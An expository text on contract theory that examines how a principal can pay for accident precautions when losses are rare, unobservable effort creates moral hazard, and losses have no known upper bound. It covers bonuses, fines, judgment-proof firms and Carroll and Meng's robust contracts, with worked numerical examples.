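# Contracts that pay for safety when losses have no known upper bound

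## Why rewarding safe outcomes is hard when losses are rare and very large

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies payments to people whose work the payer cannot watch. The payer, called the principal, writes a payment rule to influence the behaviour of the other party, called the agent. A principal buying safety may be a regulator, a customer, an insurer or a funder, and the agent is whoever runs the dangerous activity. *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008) gives the examples of a firm guarding against industrial hazards, a hospital trying to prevent medical errors and a bank looking after the quality of its loans.

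In all of these, the principal sees any accident but few of the precautions. An inspector can confirm that a backup valve exists, but will find it much harder to know whether the crew repairs it promptly. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, lists this gap among the likely causes of the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In his account, the company pushed its exploration arm for measurable results, while a slightly late repair seemed to carry hardly any risk. Economists call the problem moral hazard. The agent has a reason to skimp on precautions because they take money or effort and the principal cannot observe them.

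The usual remedy is to pay for results. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) defines a contract as a list of payments, one for each outcome the principal can observe, and requires each payment to be zero or more. This requirement is called limited liability, and it means the agent may earn nothing but never owes the principal money. More generally, limited liability sets a minimum payment to the agent, which is zero unless stated otherwise.

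### What a safety bonus costs

Suppose a plant has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, and precautions costing $10 million a year would cut that to 1%. If an accident causes a loss of L, the precautions save L/100 a year on average, so they are worth buying only if L exceeds $1 billion. First-best effort is the level of precaution the principal would choose if it could observe effort and pay for it directly. Here that means spending the full $10 million if L is above $1 billion and nothing if it is below.

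Suppose the principal sees only whether an accident happened, and offers a bonus B after each accident-free year. In millions of dollars, a careful agent expects 0.99B − 10 and a careless one expects 0.98B. The agent takes care only if 0.01B is at least 10, so the bonus must be at least 10/0.01 = 1,000, or $1 billion. A careful agent collects it in 99 years out of 100, so the expected payment is at least $990 million a year for care that costs the agent $10 million.

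The other $980 million is an information rent, which is what the agent earns above its cost because the principal cannot see what it does. The rent arises because a careless agent would expect to collect the same $980 million from this offer. Most years pass without an accident whatever the agent does, and the principal has to pay for every accident-free year.

In general, if precautions cost c and cut the chance of an accident from p₀ to p₁, the smallest bonus that works is

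B = c / (p₀ − p₁).

The expected payment is (1 − p₁)B and the rent is (1 − p₀)B. Both grow large when the denominator of B, p₀ − p₁, is small. If the same $10 million cut the chance of a failure from 50% to 10%, the bonus would be $25 million and the rent $12.5 million, which is high but within the range of ordinary business. If it cut the chance from 0.02% to 0.01%, the bonus would be $100 billion. Halving a risk is worthwhile at any level, but the rarer the accident, the less a year without one reveals about who halved the risk.

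A principal that counts every dollar it pays as a loss will offer the $1 billion bonus only if L/100 exceeds $990 million, which means the accident would have to cost more than $99 billion. If the accident would cost between $1 billion and $99 billion, the precautions are worth taking, but the principal won't pay for them. A government might regard the rent as a transfer and be more willing to offer the bonus, though it would still have to raise the money.

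The formula for the bonus does not include L. Holmström explains why with an example from insurance. If a householder can make a break-in less likely but cannot influence what the thieves take, the householder should pay a fixed deductible after any break-in and the insurer should cover all damage above it, because the size of the damage gives no information about the householder's precautions. Similarly, when precautions affect only how often accidents happen, a principal can set the bonus without knowing how bad an accident could be, though it needs L to decide whether to buy at all. But many precautions, such as containment walls and emergency shutdown systems, also limit the damage. The size of the loss is then evidence of effort, so the payment should vary with it, and an unknown upper bound on losses becomes a problem for setting the payment.

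### Fines need someone who can pay them

An obvious alternative is to fine the agent for accidents. Suppose the principal pays a flat $20 million a year and charges $1 billion if an accident occurs. A careful agent spends $10 million on precautions and expects to pay $10 million in fines, which leaves it with zero. A careless agent spends nothing on precautions but expects to pay $20 million in fines, so it also ends up with zero. A slightly larger fine and fee make care the more profitable choice. The principal's average outlay is then $10 million, which only covers the cost of the precautions and leaves the agent no rent.

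Fines do so well because an accident is much stronger evidence about whether the agent took precautions than an accident-free year is. An accident is twice as likely without precautions as with them, whereas an accident-free year is only about 1.01 times as likely with precautions as without them. In the standard model, as Holmström describes it, the best contract rewards and punishes according to such ratios, as if the principal were inferring effort from the outcome. Similarly, *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* finds that agents in "guardian" roles respond best to a scheme made up mostly of severe punishment for failure.

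The bonus and the fine both leave the agent $1 billion better off in a good year than in a bad one, but they differ in who provides the money. If the agent can lose at most $100 million, the principal must supply the other $900 million as a bonus, and the rent comes to $880 million. The rent disappears only when the agent can lose about $980 million. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues observe in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* that imposing a loss that large is often impossible for the accidents that matter most, because the damage exceeds the managers' wealth and even the firm's net worth, and bankruptcy law protects what is left.

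### Mirrlees and the extreme penalty

*The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, written in 1975) gives conditions under which penalties based on outcomes alone can bring a contract arbitrarily close to the first-best. The result covers risk-averse agents, whom the principal must compensate for taking even a fair gamble.

Holmström sets out the mechanism for an agent with two levels of effort. His argument can be restated for losses that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), where precautions shift the whole curve towards smaller losses without changing its spread. Near the middle, the careful and careless curves overlap so much that an outcome is weak evidence of whether the agent was careful. Larger losses are stronger evidence of carelessness. If precautions shift the curve by one standard deviation, a loss two standard deviations above the careless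 average is about 12 times as likely to come from a careless agent as from a careful one. At five standard deviations, it is about 245 times as likely, and the ratio grows without limit as losses increase, so a large enough loss is close to proof that the agent was careless.

So the principal pays a fixed wage unless the loss passes some cutoff z, and punishes the agent severely if it does. Write q₀ and q₁ for the chances that a careless and a careful agent pass the cutoff, and R for the ratio q₀/q₁. To deter shirking the penalty P must satisfy (q₀ − q₁)P = c, with P and c both measured in the agent's own utility. The careful agent then expects to suffer

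q₁P = c / (R − 1).

In the plant example R is 2, which gives the expected fine of $10 million found above. Under the normal distribution, the principal can do far better by moving the cutoff outwards, because R then grows without limit and the careful agent's expected suffering shrinks towards zero. The tiny chance of ruin is still enough to deter carelessness, and because careful agents are almost never punished, a wage barely above the cost of effort will attract them.

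The penalty has to grow without limit along the sequence because both chances are shrinking towards zero. The agent's utility must therefore have no lower bound, so that a worse penalty is always possible. If there is any floor under the agent's payoff, the sequence cannot continue past it.

The other condition concerns the tail, and it is just as damaging when losses are very large. Suppose the chance of a loss above z falls off as a power of z, like z^(−α), a common model for quantities with no natural ceiling. If precautions subtract a fixed amount d from every loss, then R = ((z + d)/z)^α, which tends to 1 as the cutoff rises. With α = 1.5 and a cutoff at ten times d, the careful agent's expected suffering is about 6.5 times the cost of effort. At a hundred times d, it is about 66 times. Raising the cutoff brought expected suffering close to zero under the bell curve, but here it increases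 it without limit, because a very large loss is almost as likely with precautions as without them. If precautions instead halved every loss, R would settle at about 2.8 and moving the cutoff would make no difference. The principal has to know which of these cases applies, but has little data to go on because most of the relevant events have never happened.

Holmström calls Mirrlees's example "extremely unrealistic" because the agent in it can only change average output, while real agents learn and adjust as they go. A salesperson who is hopelessly behind on a monthly target on the 28th will hold sales back for the next month, and one who has already met the target may do the same. A linear contract, in which pay changes by the same amount for each extra unit of output, gives the salesperson no reason to delay sales. Economists call a contract reliable when it induces the same effort regardless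 of earlier luck, and this reliability is the main argument for linear pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

The limit on penalties also appears in liability law, where a party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects behaviour. An injurer with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because it loses everything in both cases.

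In the model, an injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does a fixed amount of harm. The efficient level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for any accident it causes, but it can pay no more than its assets. Shavell proves that injurers with very low assets take no care at all, and that above this range care rises with assets. At the plant, the $10 million precautions lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point, which saves the firm, on average, 1% of what it stands to lose. A firm worth less than $1 billion will therefore not buy them, whether the accident would cost the public $2 billion or $2 trillion.

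Limited assets distort a firm's decision about whether to take on a risky activity, as well as how much care it takes. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even though it should not build one, because its expected penalty covers only a small part of the harm.

A negligence rule, under which the injurer pays only if it failed to take due care, gives stronger incentives than strict liability. A careful firm escapes liability, so in the plant example precautions save it 2% of its assets, compared with 1% under strict liability, and the threshold falls to $500 million. But a court applying the rule has to establish afterwards how careful the firm was, so the rule partly assumes away the problem of moral hazard, which arises because a firm's care is hard for others to observe.

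Insurance could cover losses that exceed a firm's assets, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If an injurer with $30,000 in assets buys full cover for a $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium pays for losses it would never have borne. The state can make cover compulsory. Shavell shows that the firm then takes the efficient level of care if the insurer can observe care and price it. If the insurer can't, full compulsory cover leads the firm to take no care, because even its own assets are no longer at risk. How far insurance can discipline AI firms will depend on the same condition. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) adds that financial requirements may exclude firms with low assets that ought to be operating. In an example from Shavell's earlier article, a chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars while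 its expected losses are near $100,000, so a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators able to pay the $100,000.

Both remedies require someone to decide how large the policy must be or how many assets are enough. This is easy in Shavell's model because the harm has one known size. A regulator that does not know how large losses can get has no such number to write into the rule.

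### Risk, ambiguity and guarantees

The plant example also relied on known probabilities. Economists call uncertainty of that kind risk, as with a roulette wheel. They call it ambiguity when the probabilities are unknown, as with a new industrial process that has never had a serious accident. A party that prefers known probabilities to unknown ones is ambiguity-averse, and theorists often model such a party as judging each option by the worst probabilities it finds plausible.

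The risk of a rare accident is hard to estimate from experience. A plant has a 61% chance of going fifty years without an accident if the yearly risk is 1%, and a 36% chance if it is 2%, so such a record is weak evidence about which figure is right. Mistakes in the estimate are expensive. Suppose the precautions in fact cut the risk only from 2% to 1.5%. Spending $10 million on them then raises the agent's expected payment from the $1 billion bonus by just $5 million, so the agent does nothing, and the principal still expects to pay out $980 million a year.

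One response is to judge a contract by its guarantee, which is the principal's expected payoff under the least favourable distribution consistent with what the principal knows. A robust contract is the payment rule with the highest guarantee. In the notation of Dütting and colleagues, the principal chooses payments t to maximise the lowest value of U(I | t), its expected payoff, over every situation I compatible with its knowledge. In the survey *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, Carroll (2018) presents the robust approach as a complement to the Bayesian approach, in which the principal assigns a probability to each possible situation and maximises its average payoff.

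For rare disasters, the Bayesian alternative to worst-case reasoning is less attractive than usual, because there is so little data to correct a bad initial guess. For everyday losses with plenty of data, judging by the worst case is probably too pessimistic. Even for rare disasters, worst-case reasoning still requires the principal to rule some possibilities out. Otherwise, the worst case for any safety bonus is that the precautions are useless, and no bonus guarantees more than paying nothing would.

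A bound is a value that the loss never passes, and knowing one is among the weakest kinds of knowledge about the loss. An upper bound of $5 billion means that no loss exceeds $5 billion, but it implies nothing about how likely a loss of $4 billion is. The lower bound is usually known, since a year cannot go better than having no accident, but the upper bound may be unknown.

Contract theorists mostly write about output, where larger numbers are better, so the signs need care when the outcome is a loss. Let s be the raw loss, the loss that would occur without precautions, and let m be its mean. Effort x, measured in dollars of loss avoided, reduces the realised loss to s − x. This is a simplification, since it implies a small gain in a year with no accident. The shock, m − s, is the part of the outcome that the agent does not control. It averages zero, and favourable shocks are positive. If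 the mean raw loss is $50 million, a year with no raw loss is a shock of +$50 million, and a $2 billion disaster is a shock of −$1.95 billion.

The best-shock bound, b, is the most favourable shock thought possible. Here it is $50 million, which is finite because losses cannot fall below zero. The worst-shock bound, a, is the least favourable shock thought possible, and it is minus infinity if losses have no upper bound.

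In this set-up, the first-best level of precaution does not depend on the shocks. The expected loss is m − x however long the tail is, so the principal would want precautions up to the point where one more dollar spent on them reduces the expected loss by one dollar. The tail matters only for the payment rule. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, give a worst-case justification for reliable contracts. It requires the principal to know a lower bound on the shocks but not an upper one, and for a buyer of safety that lower bound is the size of the largest possible loss.

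## Worst-case contracts when the worst possible shock is known

In Carroll and Meng's model, output y is the sum of the agent's effort x and a shock ε that averages zero. The principal sees only y. For a buyer of safety, y is the average raw loss, m, minus the year's actual loss. If a plant would lose $50 million in an average year without precautions and loses $30 million this year, y is $20 million, and the principal cannot tell how much of that came from precautions and how much from luck.

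Effort costs the agent c(x). The first small amount of effort costs almost nothing, each further unit costs more than the last, and the total cost goes to infinity as effort approaches some upper limit. Both parties care only about average money, and pay w(y) can never fall below zero. The principal knows the cost function, but it knows only the average and the worst-shock bound a of the shock distribution. It has no upper bound on how favourable a shock could be (b is infinite). It judges a contract by its guarantee, the lowest possible average of y − w(y). Paying nothing yields zero, so if a contract has a positive guarantee, it is worth paying for some effort.

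The agent learns the shock before it chooses its effort. Edmans and Gabaix (2011), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, use this order of events because it narrows the choice of contracts. If the shock came after the effort, the agent would care only about its average incentive, and a continuum of contracts would get that average right. An agent that already knows the shock responds to how its pay changes with effort at that shock, so the contract has to set the right incentive for each shock separately.

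This order fits some safety work better than others. A crew that finds a corroded pipe or sees a fire start knows what has gone wrong before it decides how hard to work to limit the damage. A firm deciding how high to build a sea wall doesn't know which storm is coming. Its situation is closer to the model in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo 2026), where the agent chooses effort before the noise is realized and linear pay is optimal for a principal that knows only average outcomes.

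Carroll later described the 2016 set-up as "false moral hazard". Once the agent knows the shock, its effort determines the output exactly, and the information it really hides is the shock. He notes that the model has the same structure as a version of Laffont and Tirole's procurement model, in which a government pays a supplier without knowing its underlying cost, which the supplier can work to reduce. The raw loss s corresponds to the underlying cost, and the realised loss s − x corresponds to the final cost that the government observes.

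### What a reliable contract looks like

A contract reliably implements an effort level x\* if x\* is among the agent's best choices after every possible shock. The obvious candidate is a linear contract, w(y) = α(y − a), which pays the agent a share α of all output above a, the lowest possible level. The agent works until one more unit of effort costs α, whatever the shock.

Carroll and Meng's Lemma 2.1 describes every contract that has this property. With no upper bound on shocks, a contract reliably implements a positive effort x\* if and only if, for some constant h ≥ 0,

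w(y) = c′(x\*)(y − a) + c(x\*) − c′(x\*)x\* + h for y ≥ a + x\*,

w(y) ≤ c(y − a) + h for a ≤ y ≤ a + x\*.

The first line covers the outputs that can occur when the agent exerts the target effort x\*. Over that range, pay must be linear in output, with slope c′(x\*), the marginal cost of that effort. Outputs below a + x\* occur only if the agent has shirked, so the principal can pay as little as it likes for them. The second line only caps that pay so that shirking doesn't become attractive. The constant h is the agent's pay minus its effort cost under the worst possible shock.

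To see why the slope has to be constant, compare two agents whose shocks differ by one dollar. The luckier agent can reach the other's output with a dollar less effort, which saves it about c′(x\*). Unless the contract leaves it better off by that amount, it will coast. The agent's net payoff must therefore rise by c′(x\*) for each dollar of better luck, starting from h at the worst shock:

U(ε) = h + c′(x\*)(ε − a).

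Adding back the cost of effort gives the straight line in the lemma. Subtracting average pay from average output gives the guarantee,

x\* − c(x\*) + a·c′(x\*) − h.

The principal should set h to zero. The remaining terms are x\* − c(x\*), the surplus that effort creates, and a·c′(x\*), which is negative because a is negative and subtracts the agent's information rent. Pay cannot go below zero, so the agent must at least break even after the worst shock, and pay rises at a constant rate from there. The average shock is |a| above the worst one, so the agent receives an average of c′(x\*)·|a| from luck alone. The distance between the average loss and the largest possible loss therefore determines the cost of incentives, even if losses near the maximum almost never happen.

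### A worked case

Let c(x) = x²/2, at least for efforts up to well above 1, let a = −0.5, and let one unit stand for $10 million. First-best effort is 1. At that effort, precautions cost $5 million and avoid $10 million of losses on average, for a surplus of $5 million, or 0.5 units.

With h at zero the principal maximises x − x²/2 − 0.5x, which gives an effort of 0.5. One contract that implements it is

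w(y) = max(0.5y + 0.125, 0).

The agent receives $1.25 million if the loss equals m. Its pay rises by 50 cents for every dollar the loss is below m and falls by 50 cents for every dollar the loss is above m, reaching zero when the loss exceeds m by $2.5 million.

After the worst shock, an effort of 0.5 brings output up to 0. The agent earns 0.125, which just covers the cost of that effort, so it would do equally well with no effort. After any better shock, it strictly prefers an effort of 0.5. Average output is therefore 0.5 and average pay is 0.375, of which 0.125 covers the cost of effort and 0.25 is rent. The principal keeps the other 0.125 of output.

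A linear contract with the same slope would pay 0.5y + 0.25 and induce the same effort, but it would guarantee the principal nothing. It would pay the agent an extra 0.125 after every shock, including the worst, without increasing effort. Flattening the bottom of the schedule lets the principal keep that 0.125. If the principal uses a purely linear contract, its best choice is to halve the slope to 0.25, which halves the effort and guarantees the principal 0.0625.

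For other values of a, the same calculation gives an effort of 1 + a and a guarantee of (1 + a)²/2, which is exactly twice what the best linear contract guarantees.

| Worst-shock bound a | Effort | Guarantee | Guarantee of the best linear contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

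When a is zero, no shock is negative and shocks average zero, so there can be no shocks and the principal gets the full first-best surplus. At a = −1, the expression to maximise is x − x²/2 − x = −x²/2. Any positive effort then costs the principal more in pay than it brings in, so the principal's best guarantee is zero, which it gets by paying nothing.

Carroll and Meng's general result is that the guarantee falls towards zero as a goes to minus infinity. Whether it reaches zero at a finite a depends on how steeply marginal cost rises from the start. If c(x) = x³/3, the first bit of effort needs so little incentive that some effort is always worth paying for, so the guarantee stays positive. It is 0.219 at a = −1 and 0.025 at a = −10, which is only about 4% of the first-best surplus of 0.667.

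With quadratic costs, a reliable contract guarantees a benefit only if the gap between the largest possible loss and the average loss is smaller than the losses that first-best precautions would avoid. For rare disasters, the gap is far too large. Suppose the average raw loss is $50 million and the largest possible loss is $2 billion. Suppose also, generously, that first-best precautions would avoid $50 million a year at a cost of $25 million. If the contract makes the agent bear one cent of every dollar lost, the agent will avoid $0.5 million of losses. The rent is one cent for each dollar of the $1.95 billion gap, or $19.5 million.

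### Why no other contract guarantees more

Theorem 2.2 states that, when b is infinite, a reliable contract achieves the highest guarantee available to any contract, and that this guarantee equals

the maximum over x of x − c(x) + a·c′(x).

That the principal can get this much follows from the lemma. Under a reliable contract with h at zero, its profit after a shock ε is

x\* − c(x\*) + a·c′(x\*) + (1 − c′(x\*))ε.

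In the worked case, profit is 0.125 + 0.5ε. Profit is linear in the shock ε, which averages zero, so average profit is the same under every distribution the principal considers possible.

It is less obvious that no cleverer contract would do better. Suppose, in the worked case, that the principal lets the agent keep all output above a target of 0.5. If the shock were always zero, the agent would choose the first-best effort of 1 and keep 0.5 to cover its cost, leaving the principal with the whole surplus of 0.5. But after any negative shock, the agent makes no effort because the target is no longer worth reaching. Now suppose the shock is almost always −0.5, balanced by a very rare, enormous positive shock. The agent keeps nearly all of that gain, so the principal's average profit comes arbitrarily close to −0.5, which is worse than paying nothing.

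There are infinitely many contracts, so they cannot all be ruled out one at a time like this. Carroll and Meng instead look for a single distribution against which every contract earns at most the amount in the theorem. A contract's guarantee cannot exceed what it earns against any one distribution, so finding such a distribution proves that no contract can guarantee more than that amount.

Start with an arbitrary contract and let x(ε) be the effort it induces after a shock ε. By the argument about the luckier agent, the agent's net payoff grows at the rate c′(x(ε)) as the shock improves, so

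U(ε) = U(a) + ∫ₐ^ε c′(x(t)) dt.

The principal's profit is output minus the cost of effort minus U(ε), and it can set U(a) to zero. Next, take the average over a distribution with cumulative probability F and density f. Inducing more effort at one shock raises the rent of every agent with a better shock, because any of them could settle for the same output. A fraction 1 − F(ε) of agents have better shocks. Collecting terms (an integration by parts), the principal's average profit becomes the average over ε of

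x(ε) − c(x(ε)) − [(1 − F(ε))/f(ε)]·c′(x(ε)).

The fraction in brackets measures the agents who collect extra rent relative to those who supply the extra effort. For most distributions it varies with ε, so the principal would want different effort after different shocks. Choosing an exponential distribution keeps the fraction constant, because the expected further improvement is the same however good a shock has already turned out to be.

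Start an exponential distribution at a and give it the rate −1/a. Its mean is a + |a| = 0, as the principal's information requires, and the fraction equals −a everywhere. The expression to average is now

x(ε) − c(x(ε)) + a·c′(x(ε)).

This is the formula in the theorem. It can't exceed its maximum under any shock, and effort x\* attains that maximum at every ε. So no contract earns more than the maximum against the exponential distribution, and the reliable contract earns it against all distributions. The two bounds are equal, which completes the argument.

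In the worked case, the exponential distribution puts 63% of shocks below zero and about 5% above +1. Under this distribution, the contract with the target of 0.5 earns the principal exactly zero. The agent reaches the target in 37% of cases, and the principal's gains in those cases only offset its losses from the bad shocks it bears alone in the other 63%.

The proof above has a gap, because the formula for U(ε) can fail where the agent makes no effort. A lucky agent cannot destroy output to pass for an unlucky one, so a contract could pay it less than the formula requires without changing its behaviour. Carroll and Meng close the gap with a separate lemma. It shows that any contract with a better guarantee than every reliable contract would have to induce effort above some positive minimum after every shock. The formula would then hold for that contract, and the proof would apply.

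### When the best shock also has a limit

The proof needs shocks with no upper bound because it uses an exponential distribution. A buyer of safety, however, has a best possible shock, m. If the largest possible loss is also known, both a and b are finite. Carroll and Meng show (Proposition 4.1) that some other contract is then strictly better than any reliable one.

The principal can ask for first-best effort after the best possible shock, because there is no luckier agent whose rent would rise as a result. Economists call this pattern "no distortion at the top", and it also appears in other problems with hidden information. After less favourable shocks, asking for more effort raises the rents of luckier agents, so the principal asks for less than first-best effort.

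The shape of the best contract follows from how a worst case works. Plot the principal's profit against the shock. If the curve bends, an unfavourable distribution can put its weight on two points where profit is low and avoid the stretch where it is high. The guarantee is then the height, at a shock of zero, of a straight line lying below the curve, and any profit above that line does nothing for the guarantee. Carroll and Meng therefore look for contracts under which profit is itself a straight line. If β is the slope of that line, effort must satisfy

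(x′(ε) + 1)(1 − c′(x(ε))) = β,

with first-best effort at ε = b. The principal picks the β that gives the highest guarantee. Effort rises with the shock, slowly at first and then steeply. If the solution would go negative after bad shocks, effort there is zero.

With a quadratic cost, a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, effort is about 0.30 after the worst shock, 0.41 after an average one and 1 after the best. The guarantee is about 0.151, compared with 0.125 when the principal has no upper bound. If b is 2 instead, effort stays between 0.49 and 0.52 for all shocks up to 1 and rises to 1 only near the best shock, while the guarantee is 0.126. As b grows, effort over any fixed range of shocks approaches its level under the reliable contract, so Theorem 2.2 is a fair approximation when b is large.

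In this example, the principal gains less from learning an upper limit on shocks than from learning that the worst shock is slightly milder. Learning that shocks never exceed +0.5 raises the guarantee by about 0.026, while learning that the worst shock is −0.4 rather than −0.5 raises it by 0.055, even with no upper limit.

The comparison changes when the worst shock is bad enough to make reliable contracts useless. At a = −1 and b = 1, a reliable contract guarantees nothing, while the best contract guarantees about 0.065, consistent with Proposition 4.1, under which the best guarantee is positive for any finite a and b. The principal gets this guarantee by accepting no effort from the agent after shocks worse than about −0.78. This is awkward for a buyer of safety because the contract removes the incentive to limit damage in the years when losses are largest. It is acceptable in the model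 because a unit of effort saves the same amount every year.

Carroll and Meng also leave open whether the principal could do better still by choosing its contract at random; their method for finite b does not rule this out. Randomising does not help in the related model of Li and Wang's *Robust Contracting under Distributional Uncertainty* (2024), where the noise may take a different shape at each level of effort.

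### How special the assumptions are

Carroll and Meng write that the argument for reliability seems to depend on "a very particular combination of assumptions". Effort and the shock must add together, and the principal must know the average shock. Together, these assumptions make average output and average pay certain, whatever the distribution. Even then, the best contract is never purely linear, so the model does not quite explain the linear contracts that motivated it.

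More positively, they read the result as a guide for theorists. Edmans and Gabaix mostly assume that the principal wants the same effort after every shock, and Carroll and Meng give conditions under which a profit-seeking principal would want that. Edmans and Gabaix do justify the assumption for cases where the output at stake is much larger than the agent's pay, as with the chief executive of a large firm, because the highest productive effort is then worth paying for whatever the shock.

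Additivity is a strong assumption for safety because it means that a given precaution reduces a small loss and a catastrophe by the same dollar amount. A containment wall that halves every loss violates this assumption. The amount it saves depends on the shock, so a contract that induces constant effort no longer makes the principal's average profit certain.

The average shock is also hard to know when losses are rare, and a principal that overestimates the average loss will overpay the agent. In the worked case, suppose the true average shock is +0.25, so that the principal has overestimated the average raw loss by $2.5 million. The agent's effort is still 0.5, but average pay rises from 0.375 to 0.5 because the contract rewards good luck as if it were care, and the principal gains nothing from the contract.

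The result also depends heavily on limited liability. Carroll and Meng point out that without it, the principal would sell the firm to the agent, which here means paying the agent a fixed fee to bear all losses. The agent would then choose first-best effort, and the principal would need no bound. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, make the same point about a wider class of models. They concede that limited liability may be less natural in contracts between firms than in contracts with individuals, though a judgment-proof firm has much the same protection in practice.

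Carroll writes in his survey that it is not always clear what models with an unknown distribution teach that an ordinary Bayesian model would not. A principal that believed shocks to be exponential would choose the same effort and could use the same contract as the worst-case principal of Theorem 2.2. The worst-case analysis also shows that this contract earns just as much if the principal is wrong about the distribution's shape, provided it is right about the average shock and the worst shock.

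The asymmetry between the two bounds is the assumption that fits safety worst. Carroll and Meng defend a finite lower bound a and an infinite upper bound b by imagining a project whose output has a natural floor but which "could potentially be wildly successful". That describes a start-up, but for a dangerous plant usually only b is known.

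## Worst-case contracts when losses have no upper bound

A buyer of safety usually knows the best-shock bound b, which equals the average raw loss m. But if the buyer cannot name a largest possible loss, it has to treat the worst-shock bound a as minus infinity. This is the opposite of the favourable case in Carroll and Meng's theorem, where a is finite and b may be infinite.

Reliable contracts do not work here. To induce the same effort after every shock, the principal must leave the agent an average rent of c′(x\*)·|a|, which is infinite for any positive effort when a is minus infinity. Carroll and Meng conclude that if b were also unbounded, no contract would guarantee the principal a positive profit. By their theorem, no contract can guarantee more than the reliable contract does, and that guarantee goes to zero as a falls.

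Carroll and Meng do not state a result for the remaining case, a finite b with no limit on losses, because their analysis of a finite b also assumes a finite a. However, their formulas imply a result slightly better than zero.

### What one known bound still allows

As with two finite bounds, a contract's guarantee is the height at zero shock of a straight line that lies on or below its profit curve. The missing bound restricts the line's slope. Pay must at least cover the agent's effort cost, so profit after a shock ε can't exceed ε plus the first-best surplus. A line with a slope below 1 would lie above that ceiling for bad enough shocks, so the slope must be at least 1. It equals 1 + k for some k ≥ 0, and Carroll and Meng's slope parameter α is −k.

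The condition for profit to follow such a line is the one from the previous section with β = 1 + k:

(x′(ε) + 1)(1 − c′(x(ε))) = 1 + k.

Effort starts at its first-best level x₁ after the best shock, b, and falls as the shock worsens. It reaches zero at

ε_k = b − ∫₀^x₁ (1 − c′(z))/(c′(z) + k) dz.

After any shock worse than ε_k, the agent makes no effort and earns nothing. The principal's profit is then

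ε + k·max(ε − ε_k, 0).

The first term is what the principal would get by paying nothing. The second is its gain from the contract, which is never negative.

This profit curve is convex, with slope 1 up to ε_k and slope 1 + k beyond it. Spreading shocks out around their average therefore cannot lower average profit, so the least favourable distribution has no shocks, and every year's raw loss is exactly m. The guarantee is the profit at a shock of zero, which is −k·ε_k whenever ε_k is negative.

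No other contract gives a better guarantee. Allowing larger losses adds to the distributions over which the worst case is taken, so a guarantee with a at minus infinity cannot exceed the best guarantee for a finite a. Carroll and Meng's Proposition 4.1 gives the same figure for every finite a below the threshold of the best contract in this family.

With c(x) = x²/2, the guarantee is the maximum over k of

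k[(1 + k) ln((1 + k)/k) − 1 − b],

and the best k solves (1 + 2k) ln((1 + k)/k) = 2 + b. The first-best surplus is 0.5.

| Best-shock bound b | Best k | Effort stops when the raw loss exceeds its mean by | Guarantee | Share of first-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.204 | 0.64 | 0.130 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.79 | 0.065 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.020 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.96 | 0.0070 | 1.4% |
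| 5 | 0.0009 | 0.99 | 0.0009 | 0.2% |

One unit here is the loss that first-best precautions avoid, so b is the average raw loss divided by that amount. Precautions can't avoid more than the whole average loss, so b is at least 1 for any actual hazard, and the first row is included only for comparison. A buyer of safety can therefore secure at most about 13% of the first-best surplus, or 0.2% if the best precautions would remove only a fifth of average losses (b = 5).

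The guarantee stays positive for every finite b only because the first small precautions cost almost nothing in the model. If effort instead cost 0.1x + x²/2, even the smallest precautions would have a marginal cost of at least 0.1. The integral in the formula for ε_k would then stay below 1.40 however small k is, and contracts of this kind would guarantee nothing once b reached 1.40.

### A contract that gives up on disasters

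At the plant with an average raw loss of $50 million, first-best precautions would avoid $50 million in losses a year at a cost of $25 million, so one unit is $50 million and b is 1. If the largest possible loss is $2 billion, no reliable contract could guarantee this principal anything. The threshold contract guarantees 0.065 units, or about $3.2 million a year.

| Raw loss ($ million) | Loss avoided | Pay | Principal's gain over paying nothing |
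|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 7.4 |
| 25 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 75 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 89.4 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee is the same whether the largest possible raw loss is $90 million, $2 billion or unlimited, because the contract stops paying for effort at $89.4 million. Learning the maximum would help this principal only if it were below $89.4 million.

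The agent's incentive to reduce losses is strongest when the raw loss is smallest. In a year with no raw loss, the agent keeps all of the last dollar it saves. It keeps about 11 cents at a raw loss of $50 million, about 3 cents at $75 million, and nothing in a $2 billion disaster, so it has no reason to limit the damage there. A reliable contract would keep the incentive constant, but an agent with a smaller raw loss could also collect every extra dollar offered for effort in a disaster. Because disasters have no maximum size, the principal can keep these payments affordable only by paying for no effort in the worst ones.

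Most people who buy safety would find this contract perverse. It makes sense only under the model's assumption that effort saves the same amount every year. How well the $3.2 million figure holds outside the model depends on what the principal knows about the average loss, when the agent acts, and whether precautions reduce losses by a fixed amount.

### How much the principal must know about the average

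The principal doesn't need to know the exact average loss to use this contract. For a raw loss s, the principal gains k·max(T − s, 0) compared with paying nothing, where T is the $89.4 million threshold. This gain is convex in s, so its average is at least k times the difference between T and the true average loss. If the principal designs the contract for an average loss of $50 million, the guaranteed gain rises to about $4.9 million when the true average is $30 million and falls to about $0.8 million when it is $80 million. If the true average is above $89.4 million, the principal has no guaranteed gain but still does no worse than by paying nothing.

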